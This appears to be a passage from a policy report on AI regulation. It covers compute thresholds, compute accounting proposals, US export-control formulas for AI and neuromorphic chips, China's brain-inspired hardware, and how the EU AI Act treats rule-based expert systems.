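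Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though outsiders can't compare the companies' figures because most companies keep them secret.

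David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use, roughly 10²⁷. If Anthropic advanced the frontier with under 10²⁶, some leading models need far less than Sacks suggests. But his concern about smaller firms has some basis, because a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost around $12 million, assuming 1,000 B200s running for about 129 days at $4 per chip-hour. A revenue condition like California's would protect many of those firms.

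Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so no fixed threshold could track capability for long.

The problem is worse for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. BackslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitored every group of chips large enough to exploit them. A thousand B200s are equivalent to about one 7,000th of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so much of the hardware was elsewhere. Inspectors could still find a project that needed 100,000 chips, but finding every project that needed 1,000 would be much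 harder.

### Thresholds as a first filter

A fixed threshold would also cover a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture a steadier number each year, but as the largest runs grew, it could exempt models that had been regulated the year before and were no less dangerous. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many more models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models.

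Given that conflict, regulators should keep the threshold but limit what it triggers. If crossing it leads only to a notification and some tests, a false alarm does little harm, so regulators can set the threshold low. They can then use the tests to decide which models need stricter rules. The worst use of a threshold would be to treat every model below it as safe. The EU can also designate models below 10²⁵, although the Commission has to hear about a small but capable model before it can do so.

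Other measures could fill part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed limits based partly on pretraining loss, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing in GPU-hours and disclose how much goes to each use, such as research on new capabilities or serving customers. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the research share from 66 to 20 percent. This accounting would cover the many experiments that produce better algorithms, which a limit on individual training runs misses.

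Dean and Larsen admit that someone determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. Their method also has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit. This is manageable for GPUs and TPUs, but converting an hour on a spiking chip would raise the same questions as the table above.

### How export controls define a restricted chip

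Export controls apply to the chip rather than the model, and they need a formula that works before anyone knows what the buyer will run. In the version current in August 2026, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* defines "total processing performance" (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, one multiplication followed by one addition. It also multiplies by the bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just because it uses shorter numbers. Manufacturers must use the chip's theoretical peak speed, without any speed-up from skipping zeros.

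A data-centre chip falls in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip also scores 5.92 or more on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one. A less strict category covers chips with somewhat lower scores. Applied to chips from earlier sections, the formula gives:

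| Chip | Operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 16 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 16 | 4,992 |
| IBM NorthPole | about 210 trillion | 8 | 1,680 |
| IBM HERMES, fast mode | about 63 trillion | 8 | 504 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 4.6 trillion | 8 | 37 |

Only the two GPUs exceed a TPP of 4,800. NorthPole exceeds 1,600, but its area of about 800 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 2.1, too low for either category. The rule also applies to each chip separately. The 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips in Dresden have a combined TPP equal to that of 36 B200s, but no single chip comes near the limit.

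The rule names neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it can cover, but it applies only to chips with at least one digital processing unit. Most analog chips have digital circuits for control and conversion and could meet that condition. The rule adds up performance over "all processing units" but gives no method for rating an analog one. A current has no bit length, although the converter that supplies the voltage does. HERMES scores 504 if the regulator treats its inputs as eight-bit numbers, and about 130 in its precise mode. A chip that never converted its currents to digital values would have no clear score.

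The rule has a fallback for manufacturers that applies as easily to a spiking chip as to a GPU, because it doesn't depend on the architecture. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is restricted. To overcome that presumption, an approved designer can certify the chip's performance, or the manufacturer or an approved packaging company can show that it has few enough transistors, for example under 30 billion. Separate limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside a GPU, would matter less to designs that keep their weights on the chip.

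Governments have had to replace such formulas before. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2006), the previous US measure of computer performance had failed to keep up with new architectures and treated cheap mass-market processors as equivalent to specialised supercomputers. Its replacement counts 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which suits scientific computing but misses most of the arithmetic on shorter numbers used in modern AI. The United States therefore needed another measure for AI chips in 2022. It rewrote that measure a year later (Federal Register, 2023), partly because Nvidia had reduced the connection speed of its chips to stay outside the original limits.

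### The entry for "neural computers"

The US list also has an older entry, 4A004, for neural computers. It defines them as devices built or adapted to imitate one or more neurons. Their hardware must be able to change the weights and number of connections between components "based on previous data".

The definition sets no minimum speed, so a small chip could need a licence for some destinations, including China, even if its TPP were close to zero. Intel's Loihi chips could plausibly meet the definition, because their circuits can change weights as they learn. NorthPole probably doesn't, because it only runs networks that are already trained. The Mark I Perceptron of 1960 comes closer to meeting the definition than a modern GPU does, because its motors adjusted its weights after each mistake.

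The same entry covers "systolic array computers". Google's TPU contains a systolic array but does not appear to qualify, because the definition requires that users be able to control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. A chip's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the list restricts it, and a company with an unusual chip would need a ruling from the Commerce Department.

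### Brain-inspired chips in China

Brain-inspired chips could in principle help China get around limits on GPUs. Many of them use older manufacturing processes that Chinese factories have mastered, and designs that keep weights on the chip need less of the restricted memory. But China's interest began before the broad US controls on AI chips of October 2022. The government included brain science and brain-inspired research among the major science projects in its 2016 five-year plan, and Tsinghua University published its Tianjic neuromorphic chip in 2019.

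Since then, Chinese teams have announced larger neuromorphic machines, including Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, and news reports have compared some of the results with Nvidia's chips. The SpikingBrain team presented its language models as evidence that China could train such models without Nvidia, but it trained them on GPUs from MetaX, which are Chinese versions of the same conventional chip.

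Huawei has taken the same conventional route on a larger scale. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend accelerators and has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. That gap gives China a strong reason to look for alternatives. The evidence so far suggests that China is pursuing brain-inspired chips as a long-term scientific programme that might also reduce its dependence on GPUs, rather than as its main response to the controls. No Chinese developer has announced a frontier-scale training run on neuromorphic hardware, which would be much stronger evidence of a workaround.

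### When a rule base counts as AI

Compute thresholds miss knowledge-based systems, but other parts of the EU's AI Act cover them. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction or decision. Its introduction says this includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as well as machine learning. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of these approaches.

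The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules defined by people. A program that rejects every loan applicant with an income below €20,000 probably falls outside the definition, while one that combines hundreds of facts and rules to reach a judgement about the applicant probably falls inside. The boundary between these two cases is unclear, and a bank has some incentive to describe its program as simple automation.

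The duties for an expert system that falls inside the definition depend on its use rather than on how much computation built it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Most AI systems for diagnosis or treatment are also high-risk, because EU medical-device law already requires an outside body to review them. A modern version of MYCIN could therefore be high-risk even if it had 500 rules and ran on a laptop. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for credit systems and August 2028 for medical devices.

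The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that it is accurate. Some of this is easier with a rule base, since a bank can log the rules behind each refused application and use the log to answer the applicant or an auditor. If a system was built without training, the Act's data requirements apply only to the data used for testing.

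Readable rules can still be wrong, so the developer has to test the program on real cases, and the hospital has to keep testing it as bacteria and drugs change. A neural network needs the same tests, but if the expert system fails one, its owner can usually find the rule responsible.
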